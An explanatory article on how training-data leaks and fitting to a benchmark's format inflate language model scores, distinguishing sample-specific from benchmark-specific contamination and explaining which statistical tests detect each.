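# Sample-specific and benchmark-specific contamination in language model evaluation, and why each needs its own test

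## Benchmarks, test items and what a score is meant to show

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers and buyers compare models largely by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a rule for marking a model's responses. Each question or problem, with its accepted answer, is called an item, though many papers call it a sample. The score is usually accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

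A score can be too high because the model has learned specific test items (sample-specific contamination) or because it has learned the benchmark's style of question without the wider skill those questions are meant to measure (benchmark-specific contamination). The two types need different tests because they undermine different conclusions that people draw from a score.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, needed to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Research groups built their systems from public data and were then tested on data they had not seen. This arrangement suits language models poorly because much of their training text comes from the public web, where many benchmarks are also published.

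Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and described a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, so a response counts only if its answer equals the accepted one. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly. The degree to which a score is good evidence of it is called construct validity, a term from psychological testing.

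### Two inferences from a score

Most people who look at a model's GSM8K score want to know whether the model can solve problems other than the particular word problems in the benchmark. In Michael Kane's theory of educational testing, which *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) summarises, anyone who uses a standardised test score relies on at least the steps of scoring, generalization and extrapolation. Scoring is the marking itself, and contamination mainly undermines generalization and extrapolation.

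A benchmark score is used to generalize from the items in the benchmark to others like them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as random draws from an unseen and unlimited "super-population" of questions. That population is the item distribution, meaning all the items that the benchmark's method of construction could have produced. For GSM8K, it contains every word problem that the same annotators might have written under the same instructions. Let s_i be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if not. The reported accuracy is the average of s_i over the benchmark's n items, and it estimates the average over the item distribution. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) calls the average over the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and the average over the wider population "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized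 accuracy.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalization. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training the model on them. They must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, but with wider error margins. A model that trained on the items fails the first condition. Its score still correctly records how it did on those items, but is no longer a sound estimate of how it would do on fresh items, meaning new items from the same distribution that the model cannot have seen.

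Extrapolating from the benchmark to the skill also requires the model to do about as well on other reasonable tests of the same skill. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the inference from a whole family of benchmarks to the skill in the abstract as a separate step, which rests mostly on argument about what the skill consists of. Kane treats the two steps as one. The comparison between benchmarks is the part that experiments can test. Across models, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography quiz. If they do not, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it is hard to maintain that the benchmarks measure mathematics rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

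A model can generalize to new problems of the same kind but fail to extrapolate to different ones. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model might do as well on new AIME problems as on existing ones and still struggle when the same mathematics involves large numbers, even if no test problems have leaked into its training data.

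A lower score on new items can have causes other than contamination. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Benjamin Recht's group built a new test set for it by the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models, whereas years of tuning to the old test set should have made it at least as large for them. Recht's group therefore attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had collected the images. Any test that compares scores on two sets of items has to account for the possibility that one set is harder.

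### How test material reaches a model

Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. In it, the model learns to predict each next word or piece of a word in web pages, books and computer code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of prompts with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, a program or another model grades them, and training makes responses with high grades more likely. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts contamination risks by phase and adds the period after release, when users become a source of data.

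Benchmarks most often enter training data through the web, because the crawlers that gather pretraining text copy the public pages where benchmarks are posted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later training stages, describes two other routes. People type benchmark questions into a chat service, and the provider may later train on those conversations. Training sets may also contain near-copies of benchmark problems, such as a mathematics problem with the same wording but different numbers. The book links these near-copies to a strange result in reinforcement learning, in which some models, notably from Alibaba's Qwen family, improved on benchmarks even when the training rewarded their answers at random. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the most likely explanation is that these models had already learned relevant material, though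 nobody outside the company can prove it.

How much a leak raises the final score depends on when it happens and what training follows. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted five copies of test items from GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP in the first 2 billion tokens (word pieces) of a 25-billion-token pretraining run. Scores jumped, then fell as the models trained on clean text, and in some cases the inflation ended up close to zero. The models then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without any test items. Larger models memorised more under fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning they turned more of the leaked material into ability that carried over to other problems. The models had at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

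Test material can also influence a model without entering its training data. A developer who trains several versions of a model, on different mixtures of text or with different settings, often chooses among them by benchmark score. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) counts this selection as a possible source of contamination. Bean and colleagues make the same point about a whole field, where the methods that suit a benchmark are the ones kept when everyone works to improve on it. The chosen version's lead may come partly from luck on these particular items, in which case that part will disappear on fresh ones. Some of the lead may also come from a good fit with the benchmark's style of question, an advantage that will persist on fresh items and disappear only on a different benchmark.

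Outsiders can seldom check any of this against the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked at 30 models and found that developers reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four of the nine had openly licensed training data that anyone could search, and for the other five the developers published their own method and figures. For the remaining 21, an investigator can only study the model's behaviour.

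### The benchmarks that recur

Ten benchmarks come up again and again in research on contamination.

| Benchmark | What an item asks for |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | The numerical answer to a grade-school mathematics word problem |
| MathQA | The right option for a mathematics word problem; a common counterpart to GSM8K |
| MMLU | The right option for a question from one of 57 academic and professional subjects |
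| ARC-Challenge | The right option for a school science question |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of a short everyday scene |
| MuSR | An answer that takes several steps of reasoning about a long story, such as a murder mystery |
| MBPP | A short Python program that does what a one-sentence description asks |
| HumanEval | The body of a Python function, given its description (164 items) |
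| GPQA Diamond | The right option for a graduate-level question in biology, physics or chemistry (198 items) |
| SWE-bench Verified | A change to the code of a real open-source project that resolves a reported issue (500 items) |

Several of these benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to its apparent ceiling and differ by no more than chance would produce. Their index compares the spread among the top five models with the expected error, and by that measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were highly or very highly saturated. HumanEval is their opening example. On GPQA Diamond, experts with doctorates score 65%, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with access to the web. The top model in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6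 Astra, scores 96.3%. Vals AI (*GPQA Diamond*) has stopped running new models on the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis (*Intelligence Benchmarking*) lists it under "Legacy Evaluations" with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

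Old benchmarks still matter for the study of contamination because researchers ran their experiments on them, but they are poorly suited to detecting it in new models. A model that would score 95% without contamination can gain at most five points from it, and on a few hundred items that is not much more than noise.

### Sampling error and statistical tests

The score is noisy because a different draw of items from the same distribution would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of this noise. For an accuracy s on n independent items, Miller gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n).

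If a model gets 80% right on each of two independent sets of 1,000 items, such as the original benchmark and a set of fresh items, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √(0.0126² + 0.0126²) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 points. If the model's true accuracy is the same on both sets, the observed difference will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, about 95% of the time. A real gap of 3 points can therefore easily go undetected. The standard error is larger on small benchmarks, reaching 3.1 points for a score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 items.

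A statistical test turns this reasoning into a rule. It starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find, which in the example means that the model's true accuracy is the same on both sets. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, an observed gap of 3 points has a p-value of about 0.09. Because the calculation assumes the model is clean, this does not mean there is a 9% probability that it is clean. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and with this threshold a sound test produces one for about 5% of clean models.

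Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. With 1,000 items in each set, a test detects a real gap of 3 points only about 40% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% would take roughly 2,800 items per set. A test that looks only for a higher score on the original items detects the gap about half the time with 1,000 items per set. Miller calculates a lower requirement, about 969 questions for a 3-point difference, but for two models answering the same questions. Hard questions then lower both scores, so part of the noise cancels. This doesn't happen when one model answers two unrelated sets of items. A finding of "no significant difference" from a few hundred fresh items is therefore weak evidence that a score is sound.

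The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue. In reading-comprehension benchmarks, many questions share one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, one such benchmark, was more than three times the naive one. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. In *evalci* (2026), a re-analysis of one public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

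For quantities more complicated than an average, researchers often use the bootstrap. A computer draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result on the new set and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula also estimates the error. Dekoninck and colleagues need it because their contamination test depends on the choice of comparison models as well as the choice of items, and they redraw both.

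## What counts as contamination, and its three levels

Researchers define contamination either by its cause or by its effect. Under the first definition, a model is contaminated if its training data included test items or something equivalent to them. Under the second, it is contaminated if its score is higher than its ability warrants, whatever the reason. A model that scores well because it memorised the answers is contaminated under both. In many other cases only one definition applies, so readers need to know which one a report of contamination uses to interpret it.

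### Defining contamination by its cause

The older approach defines contamination as a relation between the training data and the test data. Zhang and colleagues call it train-test overlap, the extent to which developers train a model on the same data they test it on. Anyone who can search the training data can measure this overlap without running the model.

Anyone checking for contamination has to decide what counts as a match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for web-scale text, found the exact question and answer together for most of the items it flagged. Other matches had the question with its answer in ordinary prose, or the question alone. Some came from blogs and papers that quote a benchmark item as an example, others from online quizzes that borrow from the benchmark. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds the document an item was written from and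 later discussion of the benchmark. All of these can raise a score, but by different amounts, so saying that a model's training data "contained the benchmark" doesn't establish which kind of match occurred or how much it affected the score.

### Defining contamination by its effect

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as artificially inflated performance that does not generalise. Testing for it requires a reference benchmark, a second set of items on which an artificial advantage should disappear. It also requires reference models, other models whose scores on both sets show how much the sets differ in difficulty.

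Write S_D(M) for model M's score on the original benchmark D, and S_R(M) for its score on the reference benchmark R. A function H turns a score on R into the score on D that one would expect to go with it. It does so by rank: a model that beats 70% of the reference models on R should also beat 70% of them on D. In symbols, H = F_D⁻¹ ∘ F_R, where F_D and F_R are the cumulative distributions of the reference models' scores on the two sets. Model M is δ-contaminated on D with respect to R if

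S_D(M) − H(S_R(M)) > δ.

In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Given the reference models' results, its expected score on the original is 37%. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated contamination is 35 percentage points.

They prefer to define contamination by its effect mainly because the presence of a test item in the training data does not show whether a score predicts performance elsewhere. The cause-based definition is also imprecise, because web-scale training data contains examples of almost any task and it is hard to say when resemblance becomes overlap. In its usual form, it also doesn't cover selecting among versions of a model by benchmark score. Finally, a developer can escape detection under the cause-based definition by training on rephrased items. To escape a test of effect, the developer would have to improve the model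 in a way that generalises, which nobody would object to.

One drawback of this definition is that it excludes test items a model saw if its score did not rise. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, treats exposure and its consequence as separate quantities, and someone auditing how a developer handles its data may care about exposure for its own sake. The result also depends on the reference models. If they are all contaminated to the same degree, none of them stands out. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this because benchmarks serve mostly to compare models, but it is a problem for anyone who needs to know whether a model can do a job at all.

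Some researchers define contamination by both its cause and its effect on test results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, describe it as overlap that makes test results overestimate how well a model generalises. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count prior access to information as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by means other than the ability its developers claim for it.

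### The three levels

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination by the reference benchmark on which a model's advantage disappears. They illustrate the levels with a model that correctly answers "What is 5 + 5?".

| Level | The advantage survives on | It disappears on | A question the model then gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The original wording only | The same items, reworded | "Calculate 5 + 5" |
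| Sample-specific | Reworded items | Fresh items from the same distribution | "What is 7 + 3?" |
| Benchmark-specific | Fresh items | Other benchmarks of the same skill | "What is 2 × 3?" |

They regard syntax-specific contamination as the worst, because the model has learned only a string of words. They consider benchmark-specific contamination by far the mildest and the hardest to interpret, since small differences between two benchmarks can affect a model's performance for reasons other than contamination.

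One model can show all three levels of contamination at once. Suppose four sets of items are equally hard and a clean version of a model would score 50% on each. The contaminated version scores 80% on the original items, 74% on reworded ones, 60% on fresh ones and 50% on another benchmark. Of its 30-point advantage, 6 points are syntax-specific, 14 sample-specific and 10 benchmark-specific. The gap between the original and fresh items is 20 points, which combines the syntax-specific and sample-specific parts. The gap between the original items and the other benchmark is the full 30 points, but that comparison alone cannot show that most of the gap comes from memorised items.

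Real models show the same mixture. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on GSM8K items and compared the results on reworded and fresh items. Among the models they detected with their rewording test, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured against fresh items as when measured against reworded ones. More than half of these models' gain from the leaked items therefore remained when the items were reworded.

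### Exact, semantic and domain-level contamination

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) sorts contamination into three levels by what was in the training data. In exact contamination, the training data contains copies of test items. In semantic-level contamination, it contains an example with the same meaning as each test item, such as a paraphrase. In domain-level contamination, it contains examples from approximately the same distribution as the test items, for instance when someone splits a benchmark at random, trains on one part and tests on the other.

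Semantic-level contamination depends on when two texts count as equivalent. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines equivalence more broadly than paraphrase. A training example is a semantic duplicate of a test item if it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP item requires a function that flattens a nested list, and the published training data of the model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job by a different method. A training problem that is more general than the test item also qualifies, even if solving the test item would not be enough to solve the training problem.

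Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of benchmark items, using other language models to judge the candidates. They found duplicates of every MBPP item and of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. If semantic duplicates count, then practically any model trained on a lot of code is contaminated on MBPP by cause. Angulo and colleagues instead ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. They class such duplicates as exposure to a pattern, not a leak of the item, because programmers would have written functions that flatten lists whether or not MBPP existed.

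Chai and colleagues classify contamination by the training data, as exact, semantic-level or domain-level. Dekoninck and colleagues classify it by its effect on the score, as syntax-specific, sample-specific or benchmark-specific. The two sets of categories don't match one to one, because the same kind of training data can have different effects. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark that tests a similar skill. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval.

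| Extra training | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MuSR) | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates of MuSR items | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| None (MBPP) | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates of MBPP items | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates of MBPP items | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Exact copies of MuSR items helped equally on both halves and not at all on the control, a pattern of benchmark-specific contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. Exact copies of MBPP items helped almost only on those items. For the unseen half, both cases are domain-level contamination, which raised the MuSR score by 21 points and the MBPP score by 2.4, less than the standard error of 3.5. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised even the HumanEval score, so by effect they hardly count as contamination. The MuSR result is less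 secure than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored close to the 24% that guessing would give on TrueDetective, the control, and may have been too weak at those puzzles for any improvement to show.

Chai and colleagues' own results vary as much. They fine-tuned three open models on general instructions mixed with leaked items, each repeated three times, and compared them with versions trained only on general instructions. The leaked items came from either MMLU or TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Accuracy rose by 31 to 59 points on unseen TruthfulQA items but by only 7 to 12 on unseen MMLU items, probably because TruthfulQA questions all invite the same kind of mistake, whereas a leaked law question from MMLU is little help with chemistry. Only another truthfulness benchmark could show whether the large gain on TruthfulQA is real learning, which would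 make the models more truthful elsewhere too, or benchmark-specific contamination, which would not.

Singh built a benchmark on which domain-level contamination cannot help. Each programming task offers four options, and the right one depends on a private fact that nobody can work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the private facts for a different half of the tasks. Each version scored about 25% on tasks whose facts it had not seen, no better than guessing, although it had trained on hundreds of tasks of the same kind. Accuracy was 3 to 11 points higher on tasks whose facts it had seen. The gain was nearly the same when Singh reworded the tasks, so this is an unusually pure case of sample-specific contamination.

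### Hard cases

A model that has seen an item and forgotten it is contaminated by cause but not by effect. Some of the models that Kocyigit and Yildirim trained came close to this, and Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) went further in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They measured training in multiples of about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount a well-known scaling rule recommends. While training a small model, they inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times each between the first and second multiple. After five more multiples of clean text, the model did no better on these questions than on ones it had never seen. OLMo-7B, a larger model, gained an average of 17 points after training on four copies of each item in four benchmarks, then lost 87% of that gain within the first 13% of its remaining training.

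Models do not always forget contamination, however. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model of 774 million parameters for only the recommended amount, four copies of the test items spread through the training data raised accuracy by 15 points. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes such differences to the size of the model and the share of its training data that the leaked items make up. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models forget contamination, but saw signs that very heavy repetition may leave a trace. Braun cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz, which found that a model can store a test item without using it to answer, and that how developers fine-tune the model determines whether it uses the item. If a model is judged clean because contamination does not affect its score, that judgment therefore applies only to that version and may not hold after further training.

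Training on light paraphrases of every test item is not contamination if only exact copies count, but most cause-based definitions include it. Angulo and colleagues treat it as a leak of the items themselves, since nobody could have paraphrased them if the benchmark had been private. Under an effect-based definition, it is sample-specific contamination if the model's advantage disappears on fresh items. Such a model has no special advantage on the original wording, so comparing its scores on original and reworded items is likely to miss the problem, and filters that look for matching text tend to miss it too. Angulo and colleagues recount that in 2023 researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items, and it matched the scores of GPT-4, then the strongest model available.

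Many benchmarks come with an official training set of similar items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that before large language models, researchers all trained on the same set and then compared test scores. Language model developers now choose their own data, and many popular fine-tuning collections include benchmark training sets. A model trained on such a set has not seen the test items, so it is clean under a narrow cause-based definition, but Chai and colleagues' scheme counts this as domain-level contamination. Under an effect-based definition, the gain cannot be sample-specific, because the official test items are new to the model. It is benchmark-specific if it disappears on other benchmarks of the same skill. If all the reference models trained on the same set, H already accounts for their advantage and none of them counts as contaminated, which fits the older practice. These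 definitions do not settle whether such training is objectionable, which is disputed separately.

Contamination is harder to classify when a model has seen the source of a question but not the question itself. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark with questions written from published case reports. A model may have read those reports even though the benchmark is private, so they give this case its own category. It fits none of Chai and colleagues' three categories, because a case report neither has the same meaning as a question nor comes from the same distribution. If contamination is defined by its effect, whether this case counts depends on the fresh items. An advantage from reading the reports will carry over to new questions about the same reports, but not to questions about reports published after the model's training. Whoever writes the fresh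 items therefore has to decide whether the item distribution includes new sources. Even then, the advantage is objectionable only if the benchmark is presented as measuring something other than knowledge of the literature. Reading case reports is a legitimate way to learn medicine, but a model that recalls which gene caused a disease has not shown that it can infer the gene from evidence.

A model chosen from thousands for its leaderboard score may never have seen a test item, which would make it clean by the usual definition, based on cause, but it may well be contaminated by a definition based on effect. Suppose that 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a test of 1,000 items. If their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 3.2 standard errors, or 4 points, above the true accuracy. The gap is smaller for related models, which tend to make the same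 mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues examined the top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard in May 2024 and found that, on GSM8K, all three had sample-specific inflation of about 7 points and benchmark-specific inflation of more than 10. They suspect that selection caused the inflation, and that merging several models into one with settings chosen by benchmark score made it worse. Luck in a single round of selection would probably not produce 7 points, but repeated rounds might, and leaked items could also have contributed.

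A model with web access can also find the answers while taking the test. The answers were not in its training data, so it is again clean by the usual cause-based definition, but its advantage disappears on new items that nobody has posted online. Judged by its effect, this is sample-specific contamination, although the model has learned nothing. Angulo and colleagues point out that this contamination is a property of a particular run, so benchmark developers cannot rule it out in advance.

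### Format and distribution

When people say that a model has "seen the benchmark", they sometimes mean that it is familiar with the format, such as choosing among lettered options or writing out its reasoning before a final number. Other times they mean that it is familiar with the distribution, the kinds of problem the benchmark contains. A model can be familiar with one and not the other.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 pretrained-only models, controlling for training compute. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones, but had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. The standard evaluation of those two benchmarks doesn't list the answer options. ItScores the model's answer as the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options with letters,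 as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead there became small and insignificant. The questions had not changed, so most of the newer models' advantage evidently came from skill at multiple choice rather than from leaked questions or greater knowledge.

An advantage in one format extends to any benchmark with the same format, whatever its subject, so comparing two multiple-choice benchmarks will not reveal it. A model may also do worse when an evaluator turns the same questions into multiple choice. That drop looks like syntax-specific contamination even if the model has memorised nothing, so reworded items should keep the original format.

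The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 59% on GSM8K, 39 points higher than predicted from its MathQA score. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was largely responsible. On GSM8K, the model could reason in writing before it answered, while their MathQA evaluation required it to choose an option immediately. Letting Phi-2 reason in writing on MathQA would show how much of the gap is due to the format and how much to the problems.

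## Why one test cannot answer both questions

Suppose that a model scores a on a benchmark's original items, b on fresh items and c on other benchmarks of the same skill. Here b and c are already adjusted for difficulty, for instance with Dekoninck and colleagues' function H, so that all three scores are on the scale of the original items. The sample-specific gap is a − b, which includes any advantage that already disappears on reworded items. The benchmark-specific gap is b − c. Together they make up the whole difference between the original items and the other benchmarks:

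a − c = (a − b) + (b − c).

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar decomposition for the rebuilt test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It splits the difference between a model's error rates on the old and new images into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting the model to the old test set, for instance by tuning its settings there. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images, and the generalization gap comes from chance in which new images were drawn. Recht and colleagues wanted new images just like the old ones, so they tried to keep the distribution gap small, whereas someone who deliberately compares two benchmarks is trying to measure it.

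### Four models with the same score

The four invented models below all score 80% on the original items.

| Model | a | b | c | a − b | b − c | a − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 65 | 65 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 65 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 80 | 72 | 65 | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Model A's score accurately reflects its ability. Model B has memorised items, model C has learned the benchmark's style of question, and model D has done some of each.

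A test on fresh items compares a with b. A and C both pass it, although C would score 15 points lower on other benchmarks of the skill. Adding more fresh items would not help, because the result doesn't depend on c. Comparing the original items directly with another benchmark gives a gap of 15 points for B, C and D alike. The gap shows that all three scores overstate the skill, but not how much of the 15-point advantage each model would keep on new questions of the same kind. C would keep all of it, D about half and B none.

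The two gaps can also cancel out. A model might memorise items from a benchmark whose style it handles unusually badly. It could then score 80 on the original items, 65 on fresh items in the same style, and 80 on another benchmark. Comparing the two benchmarks would show no gap, even though memorisation added 15 points to the first score.

Real systems can behave like model C. The MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues looks like one case, and *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports another. It studies methods that automatically rewrite a model's harness (the prompts, tools and code around it) to raise its score on a set of practice tasks. One benchmark, LiveMath, has multiple-choice questions in research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and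 the option stating this was always the right answer. All three rewriting methods found the shortcut of choosing it. With one of them, a small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score on held-out questions was therefore 60%, about twice its score on those without the shortcut.

Ding and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Some of the rewritten harnesses for it no longer called the language model but still scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks. Fresh items could not expose these shortcuts because the items came from the same distribution as the original tasks and had the same regularities.

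### What a comparison with another benchmark measures

The benchmark-specific gap is b − c, but Dekoninck and colleagues test for it by comparing scores on the original GSM8K items with scores on MathQA, which estimates a − c. For the three models they took from a public leaderboard, about 7 of the 10 or more points of "benchmark-specific" inflation disappeared on fresh items. The results therefore support a benchmark-specific gap of about 3 points or more, before allowing for the error in both estimates.

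Other studies have not scored models on fresh items, so the split is unknown. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested seven models that developers had fine-tuned on step-by-step records of solving software issues like those in SWE-bench. These models scored 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they started from. They were also tested on four other programming benchmarks, three of which used code from Django, the
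project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. On these four, the fine-tuned models did worse than their starting points in 18 of 28 comparisons, though some of the changes were small enough to be noise.

The gains on SWE-bench Verified did not carry over, but the models could resemble B, C or D. Shibaev and colleagues say that a high score cannot distinguish between explanations that include leaked problems, fitting to the benchmark's format and workflow, and real but narrow skill. Testing the models on new issues collected the same way as the originals would show how much of the gain is tied to particular problems.

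Even with fresh items, noise can make a mixed case look like a pure one. Suppose a tester scores model D on 150 items of each kind. Ignoring error in the difficulty adjustment, the standard errors are about 4.9 points for a − b, 5.3 for b − c and 5.1 for a − c. The 8-point gap between a and b and the 7-point gap between b and c are not significant, but the 15-point gap between a and c is. Model D therefore appears to pass on fresh items and fail on another benchmark, so the tester may mistake it for model C.

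### Whether the model saw the items

Presence tests address a third question, whether the benchmark items appear in the training data, and the answer doesn't determine either gap. Model A may have been trained on every item and retained none of them, or it may have been able to solve them without that training. Model B's 15 points may come from training on paraphrases, which a search for matching text would miss.

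Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how much benchmarks overlap with training data and estimates the effect of that overlap on scores. HellaSwag and PiQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, had high overlap and a large estimated gain. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and MATH, a set of competition problems, also had high overlap under a lenient threshold, but no estimated gain. The threshold is also hard to choose, because the most suitable one differs from model to model, as *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found.

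Even direct evidence that a model saw a benchmark's items in training is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) measured inflation as how much better models did on part of TruthfulQA than on new items written to match it. They compared the results with an earlier experiment that hid one wrong answer option in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to restore it word for word. GPT-3.5 restored 10% of the hidden options and had an inflation of 13.1 points, GPT-4 restored 12% and had 11.1 points, and Mistral 7B restored 15% and had 8.5 points. The model that restored the most had the smallest inflation, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

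A more recent case is the pretrained-only model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when the model was allowed to keep writing after solving a HumanEval problem, it reproduced other problems from the benchmark with their reference solutions. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. Marking all these items wrong cuts its score from 100% to 3.7%, but this assumes that the model could not have solved any of them without memorization. It could score far higher on fresh problems, but finding out requires testing it on them.

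The table describes the three tests. In it, δ is the largest gap the tester is willing to ignore. Dekoninck and colleagues set δ to zero in their experiments.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Comparison set | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence test | The items were not in the training data | The training data itself, or similar text that the model cannot have seen | The training data contains a stock phrase or source passage that also occurs in the item |
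| Fresh-item test | a − b ≤ δ | Fresh items from the same distribution | The new items are harder, or differ in a way that affects this model more than others |
| Cross-benchmark test | b − c ≤ δ, though testers usually check a − c ≤ δ | Another benchmark of the same skill | The other benchmark has a different answer format; in the usual version, memorised items also count |

### Whether the gaps add up

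A fresh-item test gives the same result for any two models with the same a and b, even if their c values differ. This follows without further assumptions, but treating the gaps as amounts of contamination requires them.

The equation holds for any three numbers, but the gaps are comparable only if all three scores are on the same scale. Recht and colleagues found that each additional point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones. A model that scored 98.4% on the original images lost 2.9 points on the new ones, while a model that scored 85.6% lost 12.5. All the models followed roughly the same line, so neither drop was a sign of overfitting to the original test set. On such a benchmark, a 5-point gap on the original scale becomes about 8.5 points on the new one, so a tester cannot add a − b measured on one scale to b − c measured on the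 other.

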